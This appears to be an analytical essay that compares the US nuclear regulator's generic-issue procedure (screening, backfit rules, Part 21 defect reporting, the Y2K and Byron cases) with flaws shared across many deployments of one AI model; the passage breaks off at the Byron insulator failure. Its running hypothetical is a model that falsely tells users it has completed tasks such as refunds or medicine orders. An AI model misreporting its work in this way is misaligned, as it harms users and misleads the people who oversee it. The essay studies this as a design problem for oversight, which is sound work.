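# Applying the nuclear generic-issue process to flaws shared across deployments of one AI model

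## Generic issues in reactors and shared flaws in AI models

In US nuclear regulation, a generic issue is a safety problem that could affect several or all of the facilities under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. A flaw in a pipe layout that many plants share is a generic issue, unlike a cracked pipe at one plant. The NRC has a standing procedure for generic issues, which runs from the first report through a risk assessment to changes at the plants.

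AI models can have similar problems. A company trains one large model, called a foundation model, and thousands of other organisations build products on it. If the model responds badly to some kind of request, all of those products may inherit the fault. Applying the nuclear procedure to such a fault raises three questions: who would issue the notice, how the organisations using the model would confirm the repair, and what changes when the company can replace the model for everyone within hours.

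### Reactors with the same defect

The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, the agency's catalogue of these problems, formally defines a generic issue by seven criteria. The issue must be a well-defined, discrete technical or security matter, and its risk must be possible to determine adequately. It must apply to two or more facilities or licence holders and affect public health and safety, security or the environment. No other programme can already be processing it, and existing rules and programmes must be unable to deal with it readily. New rules, new guidance or a voluntary industry initiative must be able to resolve it. The NRC keeps the capitalised term "Generic Issue" for problems that meet all seven criteria. In lower case, the term covers any problem that affects more than one facility, which is how the text below uses it.

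Reactors share defects because they share designs, components and methods of analysis. A manufacturer sells much the same valve or pipe route to several utilities, and the regulator reviews all their reactors against the same criteria. An oversight in a design, a component or the review criteria therefore affects every plant that shares it. In principle, the plants can share the remedy too, because finding the fault at one plant reveals it at the others, provided somebody tells them.

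In October 1972, the safety advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, received an anonymous letter listing 13 supposedly unresolved safety matters at two plants, Kewaunee and Prairie Island. One was that if a steam pipe broke outside the containment building, the shell around the reactor, escaping steam could damage equipment needed to shut the plant down safely. By mid-December the agency had asked every utility with a plant operating or under review for an operating licence to assess the effects of such a break. *Proposed Reply to Messrs. Nader and Abbotts* (Case, 1978) describes fixes ranging from barriers and pipe restraints to moving the equipment or the pipes.

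In other cases, a failure is reported but nobody acts on it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve malfunctioned at the Davis-Besse plant, and the events that followed were much like those that began the Three Mile Island accident eighteen months later. At Three Mile Island, the valve stayed open for two hours and twenty minutes, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, uses the staff reports of the presidential inquiry to explain why nobody had acted on the earlier event. Such valves had malfunctioned many times at various plants. The agency listed the failures under "current events" as "Valve Malfunctions" but had no comprehensive way to identify which ones mattered for safety.

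### The plan that Congress required in 1977

In October 1976, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff to draw up a programme for generic issues, with schedules and priorities. Congress made this a legal duty in December 1977, and it remains one. The new Section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which NRC's *Appendix G* reproduces in a history of the programme, required the Commission to produce a plan for specifying and analysing "unresolved safety issues", to take any necessary corrective action, and to report progress annually. The programme now has three stages, which NRC's *Generic Issues Program* lists as screening, assessment and implementation.

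*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* places the amendment in the context of a decade of growing criticism of the agency over safety, and its account of licensing hearings helps explain the criticism. The NRC could classify a problem as generic, express confidence in a future solution, and license the plant in the meantime. An objector at the hearing then had to show that the problem had special relevance to that plant. The generic label could therefore be used to postpone a problem as well as to work on it.

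The NRC's *Program for the Resolution of Generic Issues Related to Nuclear Power Plants*, which reached Congress in January 1978, listed 133 issues. That number overstates the danger because the program was broader than the statute required and included environmental questions, improvements to licensing, and rules that might be stricter than necessary. Case, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, counted only about 40 tasks meant to decide whether safety requirements should be raised. The staff eventually labeled seventeen issues "unresolved safety issues", a term the NRC reserved for matters that affect a number of plants, raise important questions about whether existing requirements are adequate, and involve conditions unlikely to be acceptable over the plants' lifetime.

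In June 1978, Ralph Nader and John Abbotts of the Public Interest Research Group asked the NRC to license no plant until it had resolved every significant generic issue relevant to that plant. They calculated that, at the planned rate, the NRC would need until 1985 to finish the two highest-priority categories. Their main example was the steam pipe issue, on which the NRC still had two open items and expected to finish no earlier than September 1979, nearly seven years after the anonymous letter. The NRC staff replied that the issue was resolved and that the remaining work was refinement. They added that they admitted an issue to the long-term programme only after judging that plants could run safely in the meantime.

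The dispute was partly over the meaning of "resolved". In 1977 the chairman of the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety had written that some items were resolved "in an administrative sense", although the technical evaluation and a satisfactory fix were still to come. Verified closure is a stricter standard because it requires evidence that the repair exists and works before an issue is declared finished.

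### How one model reaches many products

A foundation model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The provider is the company that trains the model and releases or serves it. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own product or work, and a single model can have thousands of deployers.

People can use a model directly in the provider's app or website, or unknowingly through a deployer's software, which sends their text to the provider's computers through an API (a programming interface) and shows them the reply. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude model family. Claude reaches people through a website, an API and products such as the programming tool Cursor, and it comes in several versions and modes. Cloud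 companies resell access to models from their own data centres. Some providers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy.

Developers also make derivative models by training an existing model further, merging it with another, or using distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the old one's answers. A derivative may have its own name and customers, who may not know what it was derived from. A flaw in one model can therefore reach many products through further training, API dependencies or shared training data. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread in these ways to future work.

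### An invented flaw

We use a hypothetical example with invented numbers throughout. A model sometimes tells users that it has completed a task, such as sending a refund or moving an appointment, when it has not. The model runs in 10,000 deployments, each of which handles 1,000 requests for such tasks a day, and it fails in this way on one request in 10,000.

A single deployment has 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 failures a day, or about one every ten days. All the deployments together have 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 a day. If failures are independent, the chance that a given deployment has none in a week is 0.9999 to the power of 7,000, or about 50 per cent. So in a week with 7,000 failures, about half the deployers have none, and most of the others have exactly one. Even that one may go unnoticed, since a false report of success gives the user no reason to check. A customer whose refund never arrives,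 for example, may well blame the bank. Each deployer is roughly in the position of a plant that logs a single valve malfunction.

The vocabulary for such cases comes from several professions, and Longpre and colleagues bring it together. By their definitions:

- A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of some explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system.
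- A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals use "vulnerability" in nearly the same sense.
- An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations.

The hypothetical model has its flaw from the day of release, even if nobody has encountered it. The flaw creates a hazard where a clinic relies on the model to reorder medicines, and if a patient misses a dose as a result, that is an incident. The distinctions between flaw, hazard and incident are not always this clear, because a policy violation is enough for an incident. If the provider has promised accurate reports of completed work, all 1,000 daily failures are incidents, including those that harm nobody. The narrower term *behavioural flaw* means a recurring response pattern that breaks the model's stated policy or its users' reasonable expectations of safety.

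### Three places where a flaw can sit

The same false "done" can have different causes. It may come from the weights, if training rewarded confident reports of success whether or not they were true. It may come from the provider's surrounding system, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), the filters on inputs and outputs, and the software that serves the model. For example, if the serving software drops an error message from the refund system, the model has no sign that the refund failed. The fault may also lie in the deployer's product, which might display a green tick as soon as any reply comes back.

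Only the weights and the provider's surrounding system are shared between deployers, and they do not travel equally far.

| Route to the user | Provider's weights | Provider's surrounding system | Who can replace the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's own app | Yes | All of it | The provider |
| API | Yes | Serving software and filters; the deployer usually writes its own instructions | The provider, unless the deployer stays on a snapshot (a dated version that remains available) |
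| Cloud reseller | Yes | In part; the reseller may use its own serving software and filters | The reseller, once it has the new version |
| Derivative model | Altered, or imitated through distillation | Only if the provider hosts the derivative | Whoever maintains or hosts the derivative |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, as a copy | None | Each holder of a copy |

A flaw in the weights can appear wherever the model is deployed, though further training may weaken or strengthen it in derived models. A flaw in the provider's serving software does not affect people who run downloaded copies. If one deployer's product shows a green tick too early, that flaw affects only that deployer's customers and, like a cracked pipe at one plant, is not generic.

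The user sees the same thing whatever the cause, and a deployer with one failure every ten days has little evidence of which cause is responsible. Comparing reports across deployments separates the causes. If unrelated deployers report the same false confirmations, the fault probably lies upstream of all of them, and if people running downloaded copies report it too, the weights are suspect. This comparison requires reports that record how the user reached the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access channel and location to fix a flaw effectively, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

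Reactors differ from one another more than deployments of one AI model do. One witness in the Three Mile Island inquiry said that the rush to larger sizes had produced, in effect, "a generation of prototypes", and even plants with the same valve differ in maintenance and staff. Two deployments on the same model snapshot run identical weights, so a flaw found in one is very probably present in the other, which an engineer could not assume of two reactors. The flaw's effects in the second deployment are harder to predict, because one deployment may book restaurants and the other may order medicines.

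The invented flaw also fits the NRC's seven-part definition worst on this point. It is discrete and affects far more than two operators, but the definition requires a risk that can be adequately determined, and this flaw's risk depends on thousands of uses that the provider may know little about.

### Nuclear analogies for AI and their critics

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, and most concern weapons or international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain for AI. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, treaties and institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic safety regulation is the most relevant to generic issues, and it is small and recent. Wasil and colleagues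 propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset threshold. Others study the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as templates for an AI regulator, and Trout draws on nuclear liability law.

None of the proposals that Hatz describes takes up the generic-issue procedure. The closest is Ortega's work on incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation, which recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Someone may have suggested the procedure for AI outside the 43 works Hatz describes, but the comparison here draws on nuclear records and AI evidence rather than an existing proposal.

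The critics whom Hatz cites object that the two domains are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect, private actors do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the technology develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without supplying a template, because it can provide concepts, widen the range of policies that people will discuss, and show what would fail for AI, including policies that succeeded for nuclear weapons.

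*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) responds to critics of the nuclear analogy by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, which involve central control, physical constraints and discrete catastrophes. This answers only part of the criticism, because reactors are also large physical objects in known places, and a meltdown is also a discrete catastrophe. The paper pairs meltdowns with a takeover by a misaligned AI, so its argument still depends on rare and enormous events. Its more useful point for generic issues comes from research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. Nader and Abbotts made much the same complaint about steam pipes.

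A generic issue in reactors can be as minor as a sticking valve. A similar procedure would be useful for AI, even if AI is less dangerous than fission, as long as many operators depend on the same model and none of them can see the pattern of failures alone. Some objections to the comparison are weaker for minor flaws. Private companies run American reactors, just as they run AI models, and people who disagree about catastrophic AI can agree that software should not report a refund as sent when it was not.

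Two of them still apply. AI has so many uses that the harm from a shared flaw is hard to estimate, as the NRC's definition has shown. AI also changes quickly, which makes it less suited to a procedure built for slow physical repairs. According to Nader and Abbotts, some plants were still modifying their steam pipes in February 1976, more than three years after the anonymous letter. A provider may replace a model several times in such a period.

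## How the NRC takes a generic issue from report to verified closure

The steam pipe repairs took years, and the NRC's current procedure allows even longer. Management Directive 6.4, the NRC's internal manual for generic issues, sets targets of 9 to 18 months for screening an issue, 1 to 3 years for assessing it, and 5 to 10 years for making the changes and checking them. The targets add up to between 6¾ and 14½ years, though an actual issue can take more or less time.

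The directive dates from January 2015. It had an expiry date of January 2020, but the NRC's history of the programme, last updated in March 2026, still presents this version as current. Earlier versions had more steps and also differed on when an issue counts as finished, which matters more for AI than the number of steps.

### Six steps, from 1983 to 1999

Between 1983 and 1999 the NRC put about 836 issues through six steps: identification, prioritization, resolution, imposition, implementation and verification.

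The agency's staff, its advisory committee on reactor safety and others *identified* generic issues. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each produced a batch of issues.

In *prioritization*, the staff estimated how much risk a fix would remove and what it would cost, then ranked the issue high, medium, low or drop. A low or drop ranking ended the work, although the staff periodically rechecked low-ranked issues for new information. The staff used the rankings to allocate their time, and even a high rank did not generally mean that plants had to shut down promptly. If an issue was grave enough that the NRC had to consider immediate action, it skipped the ranking, and the agency generally issued a bulletin or an order.

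*Resolution* meant finding a technical solution and turning it into a requirement or guidance. The staff used operating experience, tests and risk analyses, and compared the costs and benefits of several alternatives. The proposal then went through internal and advisory committees and, where appropriate, to the Commission. This took from several months to a few years. The NRC counted an issue as resolved once it had adopted a new requirement or guidance, or had documented a decision that none was warranted, even if no plant had changed anything. The "administrative sense" of the word that the advisory committee's chairman described in 1977 had thus become the official one.

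During *imposition*, each licensee scheduled the solution. The NRC normally did not review the modifications beforehand, which helped plants finish them within two refuelling outages and no more than three years after the requirement was issued. For plants already running, imposition ended when every affected licensee had committed to a set of actions and a schedule.

In the *implementation* step, licensees did the work at their plants. Within 30 days of finishing all the work, with the modified system fully operational, each licensee had to certify in writing that the modifications met the NRC's requirements. The step was complete once every affected licensee had certified this, unless an inspection showed that more work was necessary.

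Those inspections were part of *verification*, the only step that required someone from the NRC to go and look. Resolution ended with a decision, imposition with a promise, and implementation with a letter from the company that had done the repair.

### Three stages since 2015

An eight-stage procedure followed in 1999. By 2015 the NRC had reduced the stages to screening, assessment and implementation by the regulatory office.

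Anyone may propose an issue, and members of the public can do so by letter or through a form on the NRC's website. The programme reports the outcome of each stage to the submitter. It normally does not take issues from submitters who need confidentiality, and allegations usually go to the enforcement office instead, so the anonymous letter of 1972 might well be handled differently today.

The directive's seven screening criteria largely match the definition in the NRC's catalogue of issues. The directive adds that the staff must be able to determine the risk *in a timely manner*, and that resolving the issue may involve review, analysis or action by licensees. An issue leaves the programme if it stops meeting any of the seven criteria. Under the timeliness requirement, the NRC excludes any issue that would need long-term study or experiments to establish how dangerous it is. A serious problem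 can therefore fail screening because nobody understands it well enough yet.

When a proposal arrives, a project manager checks it against the criteria and at the same time sends it to the office that regulates the affected plants. That office decides whether there is an immediate safety concern. If there is, the issue leaves the programme and the office handles it under its own emergency procedures. Otherwise, a proposal that appears to meet the criteria goes to a review panel of technical experts, chaired by a senior manager.

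In the assessment stage, a team studies the risk, checks whether plants comply with existing rules, does a limited analysis of possible regulation, and recommends what to do. The NRC formally calls the issue a Generic Issue and gives it a number only when it passes to the regulatory office for implementation. Under the target times, reaching that point takes between 1¾ and 4½ years.

The regulatory office chooses between a rule, an order and a generic communication (the NRC's collective name for notices such as bulletins and generic letters), and the choice greatly affects the schedule. For a rule, the directive's typical maximum times are 30 months to develop the technical basis, 3 for committee review and public comment, 18 to finalise and issue the rule, 48 for licensees to make the changes, and 12 for inspection, a total of 111 months, or a little over nine years. A generic letter takes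 up to 18 months to prepare, review and issue. It is faster partly because the licensee changes and inspection may not apply to it, in which case the NRC may never check what happened afterwards.

If a plant could install its fix overnight, as an AI provider can sometimes replace a model, the process would be 48 months shorter. It would still take 63 months, with 51 spent deciding what to require and 12 on inspection. An AI regulator on the same schedule would still be deciding what to require when the model went out of use.

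### Why the plants may keep running

The NRC can work at this pace because it keeps checking whether the plants are safe to operate in the meantime. At the start, the regulatory office writes a "justification for ongoing operation", an assessment that the risk is acceptable *without any remedial action* while the agency works on the issue. The staff review this assessment whenever the issue moves forward.

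The generic-issue programme is for shared problems that can wait. This is easy to miss when people propose it as a model for AI, where the flaws that attract attention tend to seem urgent. The NRC's targets add up to at least 6¾ years. In that time, the invented flaw from the previous section, which produces 1,000 false reports of completed work a day, would produce about 2.5 million. A regulator might accept this for restaurant bookings but hardly for medicine orders. A flaw affecting medicine orders would have to leave the programme for a faster process.

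Many issues that pass screening still lead to no new requirement. In a brochure on the programme, the NRC (2018) reports that since 1983, 46 per cent of these issues have led directly to a regulatory product, 18 per cent have led to one indirectly, and 36 per cent have led to none. "Product" includes staff reports as well as rules. Only 14 per cent of the issues led, directly or indirectly, to policy or rules. These percentages do not measure how many plants the NRC made safer, since an issue counts as having led to a product even if compliance with the resulting rule was poor or no operator read the resulting staff report.

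### What a notice obliges a licensee to do

The 2015 directive groups rules, orders and generic communications together as ways to impose a requirement, but they place very different duties on a licensee.

| Notice | Action at the plant | Reply to the NRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information notice | No specific duty; the licensee should consider whether the problem applies to its plant | None |
| Generic letter | May request an analysis or a change, but cannot order one by itself | Usually a written reply |
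| Bulletin | Requests action on an urgent matter, but cannot order it by itself | A written reply, often by a short deadline |
| Order | The licensee must do what the order demands | Whatever the order specifies; the licensee may ask for a hearing |

A bulletin or generic letter gets most of its force from the licensee's written reply. Under section 50.54(f) of its regulations, the NRC can demand a sworn statement from a licensee to help decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. A licensee may decline to make the change that a bulletin requests, but it has to explain why to the NRC, which can close the plant.

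An information notice has no such mechanism. It tells every operator about a problem, but the NRC does not learn from it which plants have the problem or which have acted on it. A provider's public post about a flaw in its model most resembles an information notice, the weakest form of notice.

### The supplier's duty to report defects

The NRC relies on reports of defects to issue its notices, and the company that made a part is often best placed to notice a defect shared across plants. Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires such companies, as well as licensees, to report defects in "basic components", roughly the parts and services on which a plant's essential safety functions depend.

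Under the long-standing deadlines, a company that discovers a departure from the technical requirements for a component has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. The 60 days start at discovery, defined as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem. If the evaluation will take longer, the company must send the NRC an interim report within the 60 days, with a completion date for the evaluation. If the company finds a reportable defect, it must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person must notify the NRC by telephone or fax within two days and in writing within 30 days.

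A company that takes all the time allowed first notifies the NRC about 69 days after discovery and submits its written report after about 97. The report must give the number and location of the defective components and describe what the company is doing about them and what advice it has given customers.

If a supplier cannot judge whether its part is dangerous because it does not know how customers use it, Part 21 requires it to tell them within five working days of reaching that conclusion, so that they can make the evaluation. The supplier may not wait until it has found out how they use the part. This is the Part 21 provision that fits AI best, because a provider may know that its model falsely reports completed work but not know which deployers use it for medicines.

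Part 21 reports are also one of the NRC's sources of candidate generic issues. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes an optional new set of quality-assurance criteria, proposed that year, that would remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". Without that oversight, the NRC would have to rely more on what suppliers choose to report.

### When the NRC may demand a change

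Even when the NRC knows about a defect, the backfit rule limits the changes it can require at a plant it has already licensed. Such a required change is called a backfit. The rule, *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers changes to equipment and design, and to the procedures or organisation needed to run the plant. A new staff interpretation of an existing regulation can also count as a backfit.

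Under the ordinary test, the NRC must show in a documented analysis that the change would bring a *substantial increase* in overall protection, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that facility. The analysis can draw on nine listed factors, including the change in risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of downtime, and differences between plants in design and age. Another factor is the safety effect of making the plant more complicated, since a repair can introduce new faults.

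The NRC does not have to pass this test in three situations:

- The change is necessary to bring the plant into line with its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the licensee's own written commitments.
- The change is necessary to ensure *adequate protection* of public health and safety.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate.

If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must impose it regardless of cost. The licensee ordinarily chooses whichever adequate method it prefers, but if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost in choosing it. The NRC must document its reasons for using an exception, but if it needs to act immediately, it may write the evaluation afterwards.

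Whether the cost of a change matters depends on which category the change falls into, and the backfit rule sets no numerical level at which protection becomes adequate. Two engineers could therefore agree on the risk from a faulty valve and the price of replacing it, but disagree about whether the price matters. The same disagreement would arise over a single flaw in a model that books restaurants in one deployment and orders medicines in another.

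The exception for written commitments makes replies to notices important. If a licensee answers a bulletin by promising in writing to replace a part and later fails to do so, the NRC can hold it to the promise without showing that the benefit justifies the cost. Without that promise, the agency might have to do the full cost-benefit analysis. An AI deployer or provider that replied to a notice would not face the same pressure unless a law or contract made its reply binding.

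### The backfit rule in 2026

The core test was unchanged in the eCFR copy dated 17 July 2026, whose latest listed amendment is from July 2024. The 2026 changes concern which facilities the rule covers and when the NRC may alter an approved design.

According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Targets Commercial Nukes for Safety Rule Tweaks* (2026), the NRC first clarified, in January, that commercial facilities other than power plants fall under the backfit rule if they are licensed under a particular section of the Atomic Energy Act. This gave their owners the same protection against costly new demands that power companies already had.

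The proposal on approved designs would make it harder for the NRC to initiate changes. The agency can certify a standard reactor design, which companies then use in their own applications, and it may later order changes on grounds that include "increased standardization". Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, told the agency to set stringent thresholds for such changes, and the NRC responded by proposing to remove the standardization ground. The internal committee responsible for backfits fully endorsed the idea, according to King (2026), *Annual Report on the Review Activities of the Committee to Review Generic Requirements*. This was the committee's only complex review between June 2025 and May 2026.

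The removal would have both a benefit and a drawback for generic issues, because plants that are alike share repairs as well as defects. The NRC could no longer order a change to a certified design merely to keep plants alike, but it could still act where adequate protection requires it.

The proposal is part of a much larger package that the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July. The announcement does not list the "substantial increase" test among the main changes. Comments closed on 31 August, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. In September, gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported a proposed overhaul, covering existing plants as well as new applicants, to remove outdated requirements and make regulation more flexible. The details may change,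 but in 2026 the NRC is generally moving towards making fewer demands.

### Closing an issue

The NRC has changed its definition of when an issue ends more than once. Before 1999, an issue was "resolved" once the agency had decided what to require, and the repair and inspection came later. The procedure used from 1999 to 2007 added a formal closure stage, which could begin only after verification at all the affected licensees. In 2007 the staff planned to end the generic-issue process as soon as they had identified the right rule or notice, leaving the repair and its verification to other programmes. Since the 2015 directive, a Generic Issue has again counted as closed only when all the agency's actions are complete, including implementation and verification.

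The 1999 to 2007 procedure describes the final steps most fully. A licensee first formally told the NRC that it had made the changes. Inspectors then audited the plant and issued a report, and the responsible office decided whether the changes were adequate. The project manager documented the basis for that decision for each licensee. Once this was done for every licensee, the project manager wrote a memorandum to the NRC's executive director giving the grounds for closing the issue, so anyone who later doubted the closure could check the reasons for it.

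The NRC allowed inspectors to check a sample of the repairs, depending on how many licensees the issue affected, how serious the risk was and how complicated the repair was. The 2015 directive keeps the inspections and the closing memorandum but does not repeat the sampling rule.

Inspecting a random sample of plants is likely to reveal bad repairs if they are widespread, but can easily miss them if they are rare. Suppose 100 plants have made a change and inspectors visit 20 at random. If the repair is faulty at ten plants, the inspectors have about a 10 per cent chance of missing all ten. If it is faulty at only two, the chance of missing both is about 64 per cent. A sample with no faults is therefore poor evidence that every plant is safe. The same would hold for AI deployers whose own software affects whether a repair works. If the fault lies entirely in the weights and every deployer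 runs the same new version, a sample is much stronger evidence, because the inspectors are in effect testing the same model repeatedly.

Inspectors also have to check whether the required changes worked. In the 1999 procedure, verification meant deciding whether licensees had shown the *efficacy* of their changes, meaning that the changes dealt with the problem. The 2015 directive tells inspectors to verify that licensees have completed all required actions. In practice an inspector may well look at both, but a plant can install the valve the NRC demanded and still have the original problem if the NRC demanded the wrong valve. For an AI model, the equivalent of completion is running the new version, which a deployer can easily confirm, but that check doesn't show whether the new version has stopped making false reports.

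The NRC also closes a *proposed* issue whenever it leaves the programme, which can happen because it has no merit, another office has taken it over, or it needs more research. Anyone who counted closures without separating proposed issues from formal Generic Issues would count unsolved problems as solved.

The best-documented general review of the programme began in 2012, when the head of the reactor office asked for a team of staff to find improvements. The next year the team judged the programme "fundamentally solid" and said that it "performs reasonably well". It recommended the three-stage structure and an online dashboard where the public can follow active issues. The team was assessing its own agency's programme, and it used techniques for improving business processes, which are better suited to finding delays and unclear responsibilities between offices than to finding out whether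 repairs at the plants had worked.

The process may get less outside scrutiny. Under the 2015 directive, the advisory committee on reactor safety is told about each issue's progress and may review the actions taken. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports a rule that would limit the committee to reviews the NRC considers legally necessary. The rule would take effect in February 2027 unless there are significant objections. The committee would lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days, though the Commission could still ask it to look at a particular issue.

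Verification also needs people who can recognise a bad repair. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". He was speaking about the whole workforce, so losses among inspectors may be higher or lower. The directive allows 12 months for inspection, but meeting that schedule depends on the NRC having inspectors available.

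## Two nuclear notices followed to closure

The NRC notified every American nuclear operator of both the Year 2000 date error and the open-phase fault, and it followed both issues to closure. The date error was a software fault with a fixed deadline, and the date change came three years after the first notice. The open-phase fault was a gap in electrical protection that the NRC discovered in January 2012, when a reactor in Illinois lost part of its outside power supply. The NRC closed that issue more than ten years after issuing its bulletin.

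### The Year 2000 date error

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer could read "00" as 1900. At a nuclear plant, this could affect security computers, radiation monitors and the software that schedules maintenance. The NRC warned licensees in an information notice in December 1996. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, then worked with a group of utility software specialists on guidance for a common method, in which a plant would list its systems, assess them, repair them and test the repairs.

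Generic Letter 98-01, NRC's *Year 2000 Readiness of Computer Systems at Nuclear Power Plants* (1998), required two written answers under oath. Within 90 days, each licensee had to tell the NRC whether it had a programme like the industry's, and describe its own programme if it differed significantly. By 1 July 1999, it had to confirm that its plant was ready or would be by 2000, and give a schedule for any unfinished work. The NRC also told licensees to go beyond the industry guidance on risk management, contingency planning and the software built into equipment.

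In its testimony to a Senate committee, *Year 2000 Readiness of Nuclear Power Plants* (Miraglia, 1999), the NRC distinguished "compliant" systems, which process every date accurately, from "ready" ones, which are suitable for continued use even if they are not fully compliant. A plant could therefore be ready with workarounds instead of full repairs. The equivalent workaround for an AI model would be a filter that catches false reports of completed work while the model continues to produce them.

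| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 24 December 1996 | The NRC issues an information notice |
| November 1997 | NEI sends its guidance to all licensees |
| 11 May 1998 | The NRC issues Generic Letter 98-01 |
| August 1998 | All licensees reply that they have programmes; NEI adds a guide to contingency planning |
| September 1998 to January 1999 | The NRC audits 12 utilities' programmes, which cover 42 of the 103 operating reactors |
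| April to June 1999 | NRC staff review all 103 reactors on site and audit contingency planning at six more utilities |
| 1 July 1999 | 68 reactors report that they are ready and 35 report unfinished work |
| August 1999 | The NRC completes follow-up reviews at 14 reactors |
| 22 October 1999 | NEI reports that 101 reactors are ready |
| 1 January 2000 | All 103 reactors pass the date change safely |

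In January 1999, the NRC's *Year 2000 Readiness of Computer Systems at Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) offered licensees a broader alternative to the July answer. This alternative covered every system needed to keep the plant running, including those outside the licence and the NRC's rules. All the licensees accepted it. Its instructions do not mention an oath, so the NRC may have given up some formality to get more complete information.

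### Checking what the plants reported

The NRC chose the 12 audits to include large and small utilities and plants of different types, ages and locations. The audits revealed nothing that would stop a plant from being ready in time, but the NRC went on to review every reactor. Its staff used a checklist of 452 questions, according to *Y2K Computing Challenge* (Willemssen and Rhodes, 1999). Willemssen and Rhodes gave this testimony as directors of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

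On 20 July the NRC (1999) announced that 14 reactors needed another visit. Ten of them had reported on 1 July that they were ready. Much of this mismatch arose because inspectors had visited some plants in April or May, before the work was complete. But the Cooper plant in Nebraska had reported itself ready without finishing its overall contingency plan, and in September the NRC (1999) reclassified it as not ready. A typical plant's programme evaluated more than 2,000 items. Cooper's own audit had also found that a contractor wrongly evaluated three pieces of equipment, none of them necessary for a safe shutdown. The NRC made enquiries and found no sign of the same problem at other plants.

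A random sample of 42 of the 103 reactors would have missed Cooper 59 per cent of the time, and Cooper was not among the 12 audit sites that the NRC (1999) listed in an information notice that April. Those audits ended five months before Cooper reported that it was ready, so even an audit there could not have tested the claim.

Fewer plants met the July deadline than the NRC had expected. Nine days before it, Travers (1999), in *Policy for Regulatory Actions for Licensees of Nuclear Power Plants*, told the commissioners that about 80 per cent of plants would be ready, but only 66 per cent were. None of the unfinished work involved safety systems, and most of it was waiting for a scheduled shutdown or a replacement part. Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, proposed that the agency could order a plant to shut down if it still had serious date problems after 30 November, even if the plant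 met every existing requirement. In September, Miraglia did not expect the NRC to need such an order.

Willemssen and Rhodes criticised the NRC for not requiring independent verification of the repairs. NRC officials answered that every plant already had a rigorous quality-assurance programme for changes to safety systems. The industry had reported audits at 65 of its 66 sites, including 46 by third parties, but nobody had set criteria for what those audits should examine. In a letter to Congressman Edward Markey, the NRC maintained that independent verification had taken place at all nuclear facilities and that its own reviews had confirmed this. This does not show how thorough the audits were.

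Willemssen and Rhodes also found that the NRC did not know how many plants had tested their contingency plans. The checklist included a question about this for each plant, but the agency had never added up the answers.

### What the date change proved

NRC's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) reported that all 103 reactors had no operational problems during the rollover. Seven plants had minor trouble with systems unrelated to operations or safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st Day of Y2K Rollover Proves to Be Like Any Other* (2000). An NRC official said in EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* that rebooting had fixed most of the glitches.

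This was better proof of repair than any sworn statement or checklist, because the date change tested every plant's systems in real use on the same night. It is weaker evidence that the NRC's programme prevented accidents. Most plants had analogue protection systems, which the date error could not affect, and by May 1998 the NRC knew of no date problem in any system that triggers a safety function. The rest of the world also had less trouble than officials had expected. However, some controls needed for generating power, such as those for the steam generators' water supply, did require repairs, so the programme probably prevented some interruptions to the electricity supply. Its effect on reactor safety is much less certain.

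### One broken insulator at Byron

A nuclear plant draws power from the grid through three conductors, or phases, to run its equipment when its own generator cannot. On 30 January 2012, a porcelain insulator broke at the Byron plant in Illinois, and one of the three conductors supplying Unit 2 came apart. Exelon's *Braidwood Station, Units 1 and 2, 90-Day Response to NRC Bulletin 2012-01*, the operator's reply for another of its plants, explains that the broken conductor was disconnected from the grid but still connected to the plant's transformer.

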